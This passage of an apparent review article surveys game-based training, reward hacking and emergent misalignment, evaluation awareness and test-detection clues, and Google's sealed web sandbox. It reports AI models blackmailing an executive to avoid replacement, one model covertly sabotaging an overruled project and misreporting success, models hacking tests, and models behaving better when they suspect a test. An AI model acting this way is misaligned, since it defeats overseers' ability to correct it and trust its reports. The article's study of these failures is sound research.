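Liu and colleagues also replaced the evolving opponent with fixed ones. Training collapsed against an opponent that moved at random. Against Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, the model went from winning no games to winning 62.5%, but its reasoning scores improved less than with self-play. This is good evidence that self-play is a better way to use these games than the alternatives, but it doesn't show that the games themselves matter, because the comparison didn't include a model given the same amount of training on something other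 than games.

### Why poker might help with mathematics

Suppose a player in Kuhn poker holds the jack, the lowest card, and the opponent bets. Folding loses one chip, while calling loses two because the jack can't win. To find the right move, the player has to go through the cases and compare what each is worth, and both steps are also useful in mathematics.

Liu and colleagues propose that the model learned general patterns of this kind and applied them elsewhere. They had GPT-4.1 look for three patterns in 290 game records and 46,792 mathematics solutions. Late in training, GPT-4.1 found case-by-case analysis in 72% of the games and 71% of the solutions. Expected-value calculations appeared in 78% of the games but only 28% of the solutions, and pattern recognition appeared in 35% of the games and 45% of the solutions.

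Liu and colleagues read these figures as rates of transfer, but similar frequencies in two places don't show that one caused the other. Many mathematics problems require going through cases, so a model would need to do this even if it had never played poker. The case for transfer would be stronger if most of the problems the model newly solved were ones where it had also started using these patterns.

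Nagar and Tan's *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) also raises some doubt about what a model learns from tic-tac-toe. They trained three very small models on the game by reinforcement learning and examined their internal workings. The models came to rely more on facts already stated in the prompt, such as whose turn it was, and hardly represented strategic ideas such as a fork (a double threat). When a board is rotated, the best move rotates with it, but the models chose matching moves only about 57% of the time. Nagar and Tan didn't use self-play or test mathematics, so their result doesn't contradict SPIRAL's scores, but it makes Liu and colleagues' assumption that tic-tac-toe teaches "spatial reasoning" less likely to be right.

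### Are the games necessary?

In *GameSmith*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared training on games with training on ordinary problems, a comparison that SPIRAL lacked. They had a larger model, Qwen3-32B, play SPIRAL's three games and trained smaller models on its written reasoning. They trained other copies of the smaller models on the same amount of Qwen3-32B's reasoning about ordinary problems in logic, mathematics and similar subjects. Qwen3-4B-Base's score on 13 benchmarks rose from 45.5% to 60.6% after training on the games and to 60.8% after training on the ordinary problems.

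Training on game records that kept the moves but not the reasoning lowered the score to 28.8%. The benefit seems to come mostly from learning to reason in writing, and games are one of several ways to practise that. Mistral-Nemo, a model from another developer, did not improve with SPIRAL's games (43.1% before, 42.7% after), but training on the ordinary problems raised its score to 53.7%.

Self-play on the three games then raised Qwen3-4B-Base's score by 1.9 points and the scores of three other models by 0.2 to 1.1 points. Unlike in SPIRAL, the models had first learned from a larger model, and that earlier stage may already have produced much of the possible gain.

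One practical advantage of games is that nobody has to supply correct answers. A language model can also write new games. Li and colleagues generated 26 more and checked each by having a second model program the same rules independently. With the number of game records held constant, the average score rose from 59.1% with four families of games to 63.5% with 23 families. Variety also mattered more than repetition in the generated office applications.

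Two other groups ran SPIRAL themselves, with weaker results. Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *MARSHAL*, applied it to the version of Qwen3-4B that had already had its further training. The average over seven tests rose from 60.7% to 63.8%, but the whole gain came from two of them. One was AMC-23, where a gain of ten percentage points is only four problems, and the other was AQuA, a set of algebra questions, where the score rose from 39.8% to 51.2%. The same model without game training scored 80.7% on AQuA when it worked in a system of several debating agents. This large difference suggests that something other than the model's algebra, perhaps the form of its answers, had lowered its original score of 39.8%.

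In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Base with SPIRAL's published code. The trained model scored 45% on AMC-23, compared with 50% for the untrained model. The difference is two problems out of 40, which is weak evidence of harm, but they did not reproduce the large gain that SPIRAL reported on this test. The score on another mathematics test, Minerva, rose from about 24% to 42%.

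Feng and colleagues argue that the reward is too crude. A player who wins by reasoning that "King beats Queen" gets the same reward as one who wins by comparing expected values, though only the second method is useful outside poker. They had GPT-4 rate how general the reasoning in each game was, and gave more weight to games that rated higher. The AMC-23 score rose to 60%, which is encouraging, but the gain is again only a few problems.

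A rise in a Qwen base model's mathematics score is weaker evidence of new ability than it looks. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) reports that random rewards noticeably raised the mathematics scores of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, although the model can't have learned any mathematics from them. The same kind of reward did not help a Llama model. SPIRAL used the later Qwen3, and its gain on Octothinker shows that the benefit of its training isn't confined to Qwen.

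The best recent evidence for training on games comes from *GlyphBench* (Creus Castanyer, Côté and colleagues, 2026). *GlyphBench* trained Qwen3.5-4B on a much larger collection of 100 games, mostly without opponents, and then tested it on reasoning puzzles it hadn't seen. The model solved 63.5% of them, more than versions trained on mathematics or on code. Puzzles are more like games than a mathematics exam is, so this is an easier test of whether skills transfer. Games can teach a model something that helps elsewhere, but SPIRAL's ten-point gain seems to depend on starting with a base model, and other practice in reasoning can produce a similar improvement.

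### From cheating on exercises to other misconduct

In a game with fixed rules, it is hard to win without playing well. Liu and colleagues saw no significant reward hacking in SPIRAL, though they list it as a risk. Programming exercises are easier to exploit. A program usually checks the model's code by running tests, and the model may find a way to make the tests pass without solving the problem.

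Reward hacking can do more harm than wasting training time. In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* that models which learned to hack programming tasks from Anthropic's own training also misbehaved on tests unrelated to programming. Researchers call this emergent misalignment, meaning widespread misconduct that results from training on a narrow task. An earlier study had found it in models trained to write insecure code.

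MacDiarmid and colleagues first taught the model about certain hacks, through invented training documents in one version of the experiment and through the prompt in the other. They then trained the model with reinforcement learning on programming tasks where these hacks worked. Finally, they tested it on unrelated behaviour, including whether it would frame a colleague or disrupt a monitoring system.

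Outsiders can't repeat this exactly, because they have neither Claude's weights nor Anthropic's training tasks. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026) rebuilt it at the UK AI Security Institute. They used four openly available models: two Olmo models with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and two of OpenAI's GPT-OSS models with 20 and 120 billion. They generated about 70,000 documents in the style of news articles, research papers and blog posts. In the version with prompts, they told the model about the hacks and asked it not to use them.

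All four models learned to hack when the prompt described how, even though they were asked not to. With the documents alone, both Olmo models learned to hack, but neither GPT-OSS model did.

### How far the misconduct spread

The table shows how often the Olmo models misbehaved after training with the documents. Each model went through the same training twice, with different random starting points.

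| Model and run | Framed a colleague | Disrupted monitoring | Questions about alignment | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, run 1 | 65% | 4% | 5.5% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, run 2 | 39% | 10% | 7.5% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, run 1 | 25% | 9% | 1.5% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, run 2 | 15% | 15% | 1.5% | 5.7% |

The six tests contributed unevenly to the averages. In the first run of the 7B model, the test about framing a colleague accounts for 10.8 (65 / 6) of the 12.8 points. The table leaves out two tests, which must have shown almost no misconduct in any of the four runs, since the other four already account for the averages.

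The models also misbehaved much less when they answered questions than when a scenario gave them a chance to harm someone. The first 7B model showed a problem in about one in twenty answers about its values, but it framed a colleague two times out of three. A developer who only asked about its values might have approved it.

To find out how much of this was due to hacking, Golechha and colleagues trained the same models on the same tasks with the loopholes closed. The 32B model misbehaved significantly more after learning to hack than after this control training. The comparison is less clear for the 7B model, because it drifted towards misconduct even when trained without loopholes.

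The researchers also accidentally ran a version with both the documents and the prompts. In that version, one 7B model framed a colleague 71% of the time, while the largest GPT-OSS model behaved significantly better than before. Results from the open models suggest that how far reward hacking generalises depends a good deal on the model and even on the run, whereas the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) describes it as highly generalisable.

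These rates can't be compared with Anthropic's. Golechha and colleagues found that the original grading counted gibberish and confusion from small models as misconduct, so they switched to a stricter judge that counts only clear ill intent. They also hand-picked most of the versions they tested, from just after hacking had peaked.

### Why permission might limit the spread

MacDiarmid and colleagues found that the misconduct spread less if they told the model during training that exploiting the task was acceptable, a technique called inoculation prompting. The model still cheats and still gets rewarded for it, but because it has permission, it is no longer disobeying instructions.

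A toy calculation shows why this could matter. Suppose the model behaves like an honest assistant in 99% of attempts and like a cheat in 1%. If the prompt forbids hacking, the honest assistant hacks 1% of the time and the cheat half the time. The cheat's share of the successful hacks is then

(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.01) ≈ 0.34

or about a third. Rewarding those hacks strengthens the cheat's way of behaving, which may include lying and sabotage as well. If the prompt allows hacking, the honest assistant hacks half the time too, and the cheat's share stays at 1%. Real training doesn't sort behaviour into two characters, but the example shows how a model's interpretation of a task could affect what it learns from an identical reward.

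A less reassuring possible explanation is that the model learns to hack only when it sees the special instruction. Removing the instruction would then stop the hacking, but the tendency would remain. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) describes inoculation in roughly these terms, as cutting the link between the flawed part of the reward and the model's behaviour in deployment.

An experiment in *Countdown-Code* (2026) fits this account. Two Qwen models trained with an added sentence about the loophole exploited it nearly 100% of the time, but almost stopped when the researchers removed the sentence. This suggests the models would rarely exploit the loophole in ordinary use, though a user who writes something similar might bring the hacking back. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) warns that common interventions can hide emergent misalignment behind such triggers.

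A researcher could test the two explanations by adding an irrelevant sentence during training, such as a remark about the weather, and removing it afterwards. If this limited the spread as much as permission does, the model's view of the task would explain little of the effect.

Experiments with open models leave it unclear whether permission to hack reduces other misconduct. Golechha and colleagues trained Olmo 7B with six instructions, ranging from a ban on hacking to a request for it. The model learned to hack under all six, soonest when asked to, and permission did not clearly reduce other misconduct. But they ran each instruction only once, with a setting that later turned out to produce less misconduct anyway, so they could easily have missed a real benefit.

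The models that hacked despite an explicit request not to were not the most misaligned, which suggests that disobedience wasn't the main cause of the spread. The most misaligned runs in that version averaged 4.0–6.4% over the six tests, compared with 5.7–12.8% for the Olmo models that had read the documents and received no such request. But the two versions differ in other ways, and the documents themselves may have caused some of the misalignment.

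Another result loosely fits the idea that interpretation matters. Training can penalise a model for moving far from its original behaviour. When this penalty was high, the Olmo models more often wrote out an honest attempt at the problem and then hacked without mentioning it. Golechha and colleagues suspect that this is why those runs showed less misconduct elsewhere, since a model may learn little about what kind of agent it is from a hack it performs by rote. They base this on only a couple of runs and don't claim to have established it.

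### Is the setup too artificial?

An obvious objection is that the researchers taught the models to cheat, because they supplied documents about hacking and then chose tasks where hacking worked. To make training more efficient, Golechha and colleagues also removed the problems that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve on the first try, which left the much smaller Olmo models with few honest ways to earn a reward.

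Golechha and colleagues defend the design as a "model organism", like the animals that biologists study in place of people. The main requirement for such a model, they argue, is that the same thing could plausibly happen in practice. Documents about reward hacking could easily end up in a model's training data, and may already have done so.

That is a fair answer to the complaint that such documents are unrealistic, but it doesn't address the complaint about their quantity. In the main runs, the last text the models were trained on before learning to act as assistants consisted entirely of documents about hacking, unlike anyone's ordinary training data. Anthropic's researchers also tried mixing the documents with typical text.

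Training on the documents may also do harm on its own. MacDiarmid and colleagues found no increase in misconduct from it, but in two of the four open models, misconduct rose significantly before any reinforcement learning. For those two, part of the apparent effect of hacking may come from training on documents about it. The comparison with closed loopholes is therefore important, and the result for Olmo 32B, which passed it, is the most convincing of the set.

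Evaluation awareness may also have affected the test results. When Golechha and colleagues told a misaligned Olmo 32B model that it was being evaluated, its misbehavior fell more than when they told it to behave well. The samples were small, and the researchers aren't confident in the effect.

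## A fictional company's email: behaviour when the model suspects a test

The Olmo model in the last experiment misbehaved less after the researchers told it that it was in a test. Anthropic had already found a similar pattern by asking a model what it believed. In its June 2025 study, *Agentic Misalignment*, the company put models in charge of email at an invented firm and gave them a motive to harm someone there.

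In the best-known scenario, the model has a harmless business task and access to the firm's email. It learns from the inbox that it will soon lose its place to another AI system, and that Kyle, the executive behind the decision, is having an affair. It can accept the replacement or threaten to expose him. An earlier version, with an engineer in Kyle's place, appeared in the system card for Claude 4, from which Willison quotes. (A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a model.)

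Anthropic ran its scenarios on 16 models from several companies. *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate* (Nolan, 2025) gives the blackmail rates for five of them. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash used blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In other runs, Claude emailed Kyle's wife about the affair, and Gemini sent the incriminating messages to the whole company.

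Aengus Lynch, the study's lead author, went through hundreds of prompts to produce these rates, according to his post in thezvi's *Tales of Agentic Misalignment*. He added details that closed off other options: the chief executive was unreachable, colleagues had already failed to change the decision, and the deadline was close. He had tuned the prompts on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and they worked unchanged on other companies' models, so a quirk of one model is unlikely to explain the results. But the models learned from overlapping text, so they may also have learned the same pattern for how a story with these details continues.

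### What Claude said it believed

Anthropic also asked Claude Opus 4 whether the scenario was real. The model blackmailed in 55% of the runs where it concluded that the scenario was real, and in 6.5% of those where it concluded that the scenario was a test.

Both figures are far below 96%, so no weighted average of the two can reach it. The two experiments must therefore have differed in some other way. Asking the question may itself have made Claude more careful.

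The split is a correlation, because Anthropic didn't assign the beliefs. Claude formed its belief and chose its action in the same run, so something else could have influenced both. Suppose Claude is careful in half the runs and hasty in the other half. In careful runs it concludes "test" 80% of the time, and in hasty runs 20% of the time. Whatever it concludes, it blackmails in 10% of careful runs and 50% of hasty ones. Blackmail then occurs in 18% of the "test" runs and 42% of the "real" ones, although the belief has no effect. A gap as large as the one observed could arise this way, but the link would have to be strong, with Claude concluding "test" in about nine in ten careful runs and "real" in about nine in ten hasty ones.

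A model's inclinations could also affect whether it treats the situation as a test. A model already inclined to blackmail Kyle may rationalize treating the situation as real, while one inclined to avoid the dilemma may dismiss it as a test.

### What a blackmail rate is made of

Let q be the share of runs in which the model takes the scenario for a test, t the blackmail rate in those runs, and r the rate in the rest. Then

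measured rate = q × t + (1 − q) × r

If Claude takes half the runs for a test, its figures give

0.5 × 6.5% + 0.5 × 55% ≈ 31%

Suppose a newer model has the same t and r but recognises the test in 90% of runs. A developer would see the measured blackmail rate fall by almost two thirds, to about 11%, even though the new model blackmails just as often when it thinks the situation is real.

This makes later improvements hard to interpret. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues note in *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (2026) that Anthropic has since reported substantial progress on the original blackmail tests. The progress may well be real, but a lower rate alone doesn't show whether r fell or q rose. Newer models may simply recognise the scenario, because so many people have written about Kyle's affair.

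Even r is not the rate to expect at a real company, because it was measured at an invented company that the model took for real, with most of the alternatives closed off. Outside tests, q is also above zero, since models sometimes take real systems for simulated ones, as they did in several cyber exercises.

### How researchers measure the suspicion

The most direct way to measure evaluation awareness is to ask models whether something is a test. According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues, 2026), Needham and colleagues had models classify transcripts as tests or ordinary use in 2025, and frontier models did well above chance. But a model that can spot a test when asked may not have considered whether it was being tested while doing the task.

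Developers therefore also have a second model search the written reasoning for remarks about being in a test. This misses any suspicion that the model doesn't write down. The UK AI Security Institute tried both methods on two versions of Claude, and they moved in opposite directions:

| | Claude Opus 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Identified the test when asked afterwards | 12.5% | 45.5% |
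| Mentioned a test without being asked | 11.0% | 2.3% |

A developer who only read the reasoning would have concluded that the newer model suspected tests less often.

A further method looks inside the model. While a model reads, it turns the text into long lists of numbers called activations. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, used 16 pairs of prompts that differed in whether the model was supposedly talking to a real user or an AI evaluator, and computed

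direction = average of (activations for "real user" − activations for "evaluator")

They then scored new prompts by how far the resulting activations pointed in this direction. In six open models, at the best layer, a real user's prompt outscored a benchmark question more than 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The score may partly reflect differences in style between benchmark questions and chat messages. The score hardly predicted what the models wrote about tests, with a correlation below 0.19 in every model.

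Checking such methods is hard because nobody knows what the model recognised. Donnelly and colleagues tried to create a case with a known answer. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to print § in its answer whenever it judged a prompt to be a test, without mentioning the test in its reasoning. They then tried to predict the sign from the activations before it appeared, using ten probes like the one above and two other kinds of method, but none predicted it reliably.

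However, the trained model rarely printed the sign in the scenarios discussed here. On prompts from *Agentic Misalignment*, the original Qwen model voiced suspicion of a test in 13.5% of runs. The trained model printed the sign in 0.2%, and in only 0.4% when its instructions stated that it was in an evaluation. The result is therefore a reason for caution about internal measurements in general, but it reveals little about blackmail scenarios.

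### How training increases it

Models voice suspicion that they are being tested more often as reinforcement learning goes on. In a 2025 talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported rates of 1–2% in Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% in experimental models trained with reinforcement learning. These are different models, so training may not explain the whole gap. Hobbhahn also described a very small training run that provides better evidence. The rate rose even though the researchers had first removed the examples in which the model mentioned a test. Hobbhahn expects the same rise in any model that learns from reinforcement learning tasks.

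The open Olmo models allow a cleaner comparison, because two versions differ only in about three extra weeks of reinforcement learning. *Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) reports that the rate of eval-awareness roughly doubled in that time. A plausible reason is that reinforcement learning scores every attempt, so a model scores higher if it works out what the grader rewards. Hobbhahn describes models that search the test computer for files with names like "grader.py".

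### Does the belief change the behaviour?

To find out whether a model behaves differently when it believes it is being tested, researchers have to change that belief and nothing else. The simplest way is to tell the model it is being tested. *Value Leakage* (2026), a study of how models' own values silently bias their answers, added a sentence before each prompt saying that it was part of an evaluation designed to test the model's behaviour. The bias fell in almost all the models tested, often by a lot. This is good evidence of an effect, but the sentence may also work as a hint to behave well.

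Researchers can also edit the model's reasoning. According to the summary of Hobbhahn's talk, removing thoughts about a test made covert harmful acts more common, and inserting such thoughts made the acts rarer. Donnelly and colleagues cite another study, on open models, in which similar edits had little or no effect.

In activation steering, the researcher leaves the text unchanged and adds a direction like the one Heidari and colleagues computed to the model's activations as it writes, or subtracts it from them. When Anthropic suppressed Claude Opus 4.6's internal representations of being tested, the model became modestly more willing to help with misuse and to obey harmful instructions from whoever had set it up, but its behaviour otherwise changed little. Thezvi quotes two possible explanations from Anthropic. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to help with misuse in deployment than in tests,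 or thinking "this might be a test" may be one of the ways it recognises a suspicious request, in which case it would have the same thought when a real criminal asked.

The summary *Evaluation Awareness* reports similar results from steering Claude Mythos Preview, with limited effects on deception and power-seeking. In Opus 4.7, Anthropic found a slightly larger but still modest effect on deception. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), suppressing the signal in two models didn't make them more inclined to protect themselves. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed awareness of being tested most often (42.6%) and had a low rate of self-preservation, but the researchers couldn't steer it, so they couldn't tell whether the low rate reflected good behaviour or suspicion of a test.

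Most of these experiments found effects in the same direction as Opus 4's answers, but Anthropic's steering effects are far smaller than an eightfold difference. Steering may also have failed to remove the model's belief that it was being tested. Thezvi reports that steering reduced what Opus 4.6 wrote about tests more than it reduced the model's unstated awareness of them. None of these experiments repeated the email scenario with Opus 4, so we don't know how much of the difference between 55% and 6.5% was caused by that belief.

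### The 2026 system cards

Anthropic now reports a score based on internal readings. An investigator examines each transcript from its automated audits with tools that read the model's activations, and a judge rates the evidence from 1 to 10. A rating of 6 or more means that the readings connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice. Cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, collects the shares of transcripts at that level:

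| Model | Rated 6 or higher |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 32% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 35% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 36% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 43% |

The true q could be much higher than these percentages, because a run in which the model recognises the test but acts as it would have anyway gets a lower rating. Cheema's main complaint is that the card for Mythos 5.2 doesn't report whether the awareness made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

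The missing numbers matter because the correction depends heavily on q. Rearranging the formula gives

r = (measured rate − q × t) / (1 − q)

Suppose an audit finds misconduct in 2% of runs, and the model never misbehaves when it suspects a test. If it suspects a test in 43% of runs, the misconduct rate in the other runs is 3.5%, which is not a large change. If it suspects a test in 90% of runs, the rate in the other runs is 20%.

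Anthropic has described the effects as modest in earlier cards. Its card for Claude Sonnet 5 reports significantly more voiced awareness than in previous models, and its card for Opus 4.8 mentions "concerning hints" of awareness and of reasoning about grading. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 still rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low. These are Anthropic's judgements of its own models. Kumari's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* explains that the company's 2026 Risk Report also concedes that models may recognise tests more consistently than researchers believe.

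### When suspicion makes behaviour worse

So far, suspicion has made the models look safer than they are, but it can also make them look more dangerous than they are. In *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight*, Schoen and Nitishinskaya (2026) study models that reason about how someone will score or monitor them. In the version on OpenAI's site, they explain that a model may correctly recognise a safety test but wrongly guess that it will be rewarded for following every instruction, including dangerous ones.

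In that case t is higher than r. Suppose a model obeys a dangerous instruction in 40% of the runs it takes for a test and 5% of the others. If q is one half, the measured rate is 22.5%, so the test overstates the 5% rate by a factor of 4.5.

Sycophancy could have the same effect. *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026) argues that some misconduct in tests is a performance for the researchers. Training models to be more sycophantic made them better at noticing signs of a test. In GPT-OSS-20b, steering towards sycophancy raised evaluation awareness about as much as steering towards scheming did. These results fit the argument, but they don't show that any particular act of blackmail was a performance.

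Lynch and colleagues' follow-up includes a possible example. Gemini 3.1 Pro plays a research agent on a fictional project that is about to remove a model's internal representations of introspection. Gemini has objected, and the project lead has overruled it. In one run, Gemini replaced the file that controlled the removal with one full of zeros, let the training finish and reported success. It admitted what it had done only when the lead asked pointed questions.

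Gemini sabotaged the project covertly in 11 of 20 runs. The 11 other models combined did so once in 220 runs. Gemini also voiced suspicion of a test more often than any other model, in 12 of its 20 runs. It sabotaged covertly in seven of those 12 and in four of the other eight. With one fewer sabotage among the 12, the two rates would have been equal, so we can't tell from these runs whether suspicion encouraged the sabotage.

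### Was the email scenario too contrived?

Anthropic conceded much of this criticism in the original study. Its researchers wrote that they had forced models into "binary choices between failure and harm", and that real deployments usually offer better options. In another scenario, the model could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert, and the researchers called this setup "extremely contrived".

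The blogger nostalgebraist dismissed the whole approach as unserious, arguing in part that the firm's plans might give a model legitimate reasons to resist replacement. Evan Hubinger of Anthropic replied that Claude shouldn't blackmail anyone even in an unrealistic scenario, and that one clear case is enough to show that its training has failed somewhere.

Nostalgebraist then rewrote the scenarios to be closer to real use and to give the model less reason to worry about its replacement. Claude Opus 4 still often schemed to preserve itself, which nostalgebraist found more alarming than Anthropic's own results. This is better evidence than a repeat of the original test, because a critic was trying to make the effect go away, though thezvi's account doesn't say how often the model schemed.

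Another critic attributed the self-preservation to one line in the instructions about the model's ability to keep pursuing its goals. Lynch replied that the behaviour persists without that line.

Thezvi argues that misconduct in an unrealistic test is, if anything, more worrying than in a realistic one, because a model that recognises a test should behave as well as it can. This argument holds only if suspicion makes models behave better. If a model blackmails Kyle because it thinks the researchers want a villain, the blackmail is still a fault, but it is a poor guide to what the model would do to a real executive.

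Hubinger's reply is a good defence of the study as a search for failures, but it doesn't support treating 96% as a forecast. In the follow-up, Lynch and colleagues warn that they looked for interesting failures and tailored details to particular models. A low rate for a model may only mean that they hadn't found a version of the scenario that makes it fail.

In 2025, Lynch attributed the lack of real cases to limits on deployed agents, which often couldn't send email or act without approval. Many agents now have wider permissions. The follow-up describes a real incident in which a volunteer maintainer of the software library matplotlib rejected an OpenClaw agent's code, and the agent published a personal attack on him to make him change his mind. This is roughly the kind of coercion seen in the email scenario, but it is one case, and the owner's instructions may have influenced the agent,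 as may have happened on Moltbook.

### Tests built from real conversations

One way to make a test harder to recognise is to build it from real conversations. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI take conversations that users had with an older model, cut each one off after a user's message, and have the new model write the next reply. Other models check the replies for 20 kinds of misconduct. The researchers use the share of bad replies to forecast how often the new model will misbehave after release, then compare the forecast with real use.

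When asked, GPT-5.2 classified 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of these replayed ones as tests, compared with 99–100% of traditional tests. Its reasoning mentioned an alignment test in 26.8% of runs in one set of traditional tests, and in well under 0.1% of real and replayed conversations. If a model recognises tests about as often while working as it does when asked, q is near 1 in traditional tests, and a clean result provides almost no information about r.

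The forecasts were useful but far from exact. The researchers could compare their method with OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts in 13 cases where a type of misconduct became at least 1.5 times more or less common with a new release. Their method predicted the direction of the change in 12 of these cases, while the difficult prompts got seven right. For GPT-5.4, the method's overall score was no better than that of assuming nothing would change. The largest error was for a trick in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while pretending to search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues mostly blame differences between their test set-up and the live product.

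Agent sessions are harder to replay because the agents' tools depend on files and services that have since changed. The researchers had a language model simulate the tools' replies for about 120,000 coding sessions by OpenAI employees. The simulator had access to the original session, a copy of the code from that time, past tool replies and read-only network services. Another model then tried to tell simulated sessions from real ones. It mistook the simulated session for the real one 49.5% of the time, about as often as if it had guessed. When the simulator had none of these aids, the rate was 11.6%.

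Outsiders don't have OpenAI's logs, but they can use WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. Forecasts based on WildChat were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 for those based on OpenAI's recent data.

Replaying ordinary use can't replace the email scenario, though. Williams and colleagues point out that a catastrophe that happens once in 10 million conversations is unlikely to appear among a million (the chance is about 10%). Hardly any real inbox contains a plan to replace the model, an affair and a deadline, so researchers have to stage that combination to see what a model would do. Anthropic gives this as its reason for testing models in simulated high-stakes situations.

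A researcher could combine the two methods by taking a real office session, adding one email announcing the model's replacement, and measuring both the misconduct and how often the model believes the session is a test. Adding the affair and the deadline one at a time would then show which detail makes the model suspect a test. Google has instead tried to remove such clues from the surroundings by building a sealed imitation of the web.

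## Mirror Dimension: Google's sealed imitation of the web

Mirror Dimension is a closed network of imitation websites where Google tests the agent behind auto browse, a feature of its Chrome browser. A user asks for something in ordinary words, and the agent visits websites, clicks and fills in forms to get it done. Aaron Selya and Charles Qian of the Chrome security team described the network on 19 November 2026 in Google's *Mirror Dimension for Agents*.

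Mirror Dimension is both a sandbox and a simulation. Its builders, like those of other fake websites, wanted tests that they could repeat exactly and that couldn't harm real sites. They also wanted to keep the agent from noticing that the sites were fake, because a model that suspects a test may behave differently.

### One request for a page

In Google's example, a user asks the agent to go to their YouTube account and download the latest episode of a podcast before a flight. The user gives no web address, so the model has to work out that it needs YouTube's. It enters the address in a copy of Chrome that runs without a visible window. This copy runs inside gVisor, a program that isolates it from the rest of the computer.

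Chrome would normally look up the address in the internet's directory and connect to YouTube's computers. The sandbox instead intercepts the connection before it leaves and passes it to a proxy, a local program that answers in place of the real site. The proxy sends back a page from an imitation of YouTube. The agent sees this page under YouTube's usual address, and its later requests take the same route.

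An ordinary copy of Chrome would show an error instead of the page because the server would lack a valid certificate, which could mean that someone is intercepting the connection. A certificate is a digital document in which an organisation trusted by the browser confirms that the server belongs to that address. No such organisation would knowingly certify a test server posing as someone else's shop. An unencrypted connection would avoid the check, but Chrome would then warn that the site is "Not Secure".

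The engineers solved this by creating their own certificate authority and adding it to the sandboxed Chrome's list of trusted authorities. The proxy generates a certificate for each address on demand, and Chrome accepts it. An attacker on the network couldn't do the same to an ordinary user, because adding an authority to the list requires administrative control of the user's computer.

Because the requests never leave the sandbox, the agent's mistakes don't reach real sites. This partly answers critics such as Carmela Troncoso of the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy, who complained in an interview quoted in El Español's *La IA a través del espejo* that developers test AI quite unsafely. But Google says the agents in these tests have no hacking abilities, according to Infobae's *Qué es la “dimensión espejo” de Google* (2026). The fact that they stay inside is therefore weak evidence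 that the sandbox would hold an agent that tried to get out.

### Sites that remember, then forget

AI agents also build the sites. A person describes what the tested agent should be able to do, such as buying something with a discount code. A research agent turns this into a specification, which for a shop might include filters, a cart that keeps its contents, a check that the discount code is valid and a checkout with several steps. A builder agent writes the site, and critic agents test it by looking at screenshots, clicking buttons, entering invalid data in forms and checking the layout at different screen sizes. The builder fixes the faults they find, and the critics check again because a fix can cause a new fault.

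The sites have to remember what a visitor did. If the tested agent puts a lamp in its cart, looks at another one and returns to find the cart empty, it can't finish the task and may conclude that the shop is fake. Google found that agents often noticed such signs when a site felt static or half-finished. Saved copies of real pages would have this problem. Mind2Web, the predecessor of one of the live tests Microsoft used, has 2,350 tasks from 137 websites, but the model only predicts each next action on a stored page that can't respond.

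Every run starts with the sites in the same clean state. Otherwise, if one agent left a lamp in the cart, the next would start with a different task, and the engineers couldn't tell whether a change in the result came from the agent or the cart. But resetting the sites could make them less realistic. If the imitation of YouTube always starts in the same state, its "latest episode" never changes, and a model with access to the date might detect that the channel has posted nothing for months.

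The critic agents' checks may also make the sites too good, because they look for faulty forms, programming errors and missing labels, all of which are common on real sites. An agent that finds buttons by their labels will do well on pages where another agent has checked every label, but may do worse on a small hotel's booking page that nobody has checked. The critic agents also compare each site with general standards for web pages, so a shop can pass every check without much resemblance to any real shop. ShopGym's imitation shops, which copied particular real shops, were easier than the originals for some tasks.

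The size of the network is somewhat unclear. Google first mentions "thousands of simulated websites", but later describes the challenge as maintaining "hundreds of interactive, stateful web pages". Perhaps only some of the sites support long tasks.

### The clues that revealed the test

The simplest way to host imitation sites is to put them all under one test address, with the name of the imitated site at the end. In Google's illustration, this address begins with "fake-sandbox-sites". An agent would never work out such an address on its own, so the engineers would have to put it in the user's request. They found that this easily made models suspect a test, so they intercept traffic to familiar addresses instead.

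Another clue came from the attacks that the engineers add to pages. They originally chose an attack with a parameter, an extra piece of text at the end of the page's address. Models often noticed it and realised that they were in a test, according to Mediasat's *Google built an isolated internet to test Chrome’s AI agents* (2026). The attack's identifier now travels in a header, a part of the request that the browser sends but doesn't display. The server reads it and puts the attack into the page, and the address looks normal. (A second report by Infobae lists invisible injection through headers among the dangers that the environment protects agents from, but the header is just how the engineers select an attack.)

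Other test environments may have the same weakness. *REAL*, a public benchmark with imitations of 11 widely used websites, also lets testers set up errors and delays through URL parameters.

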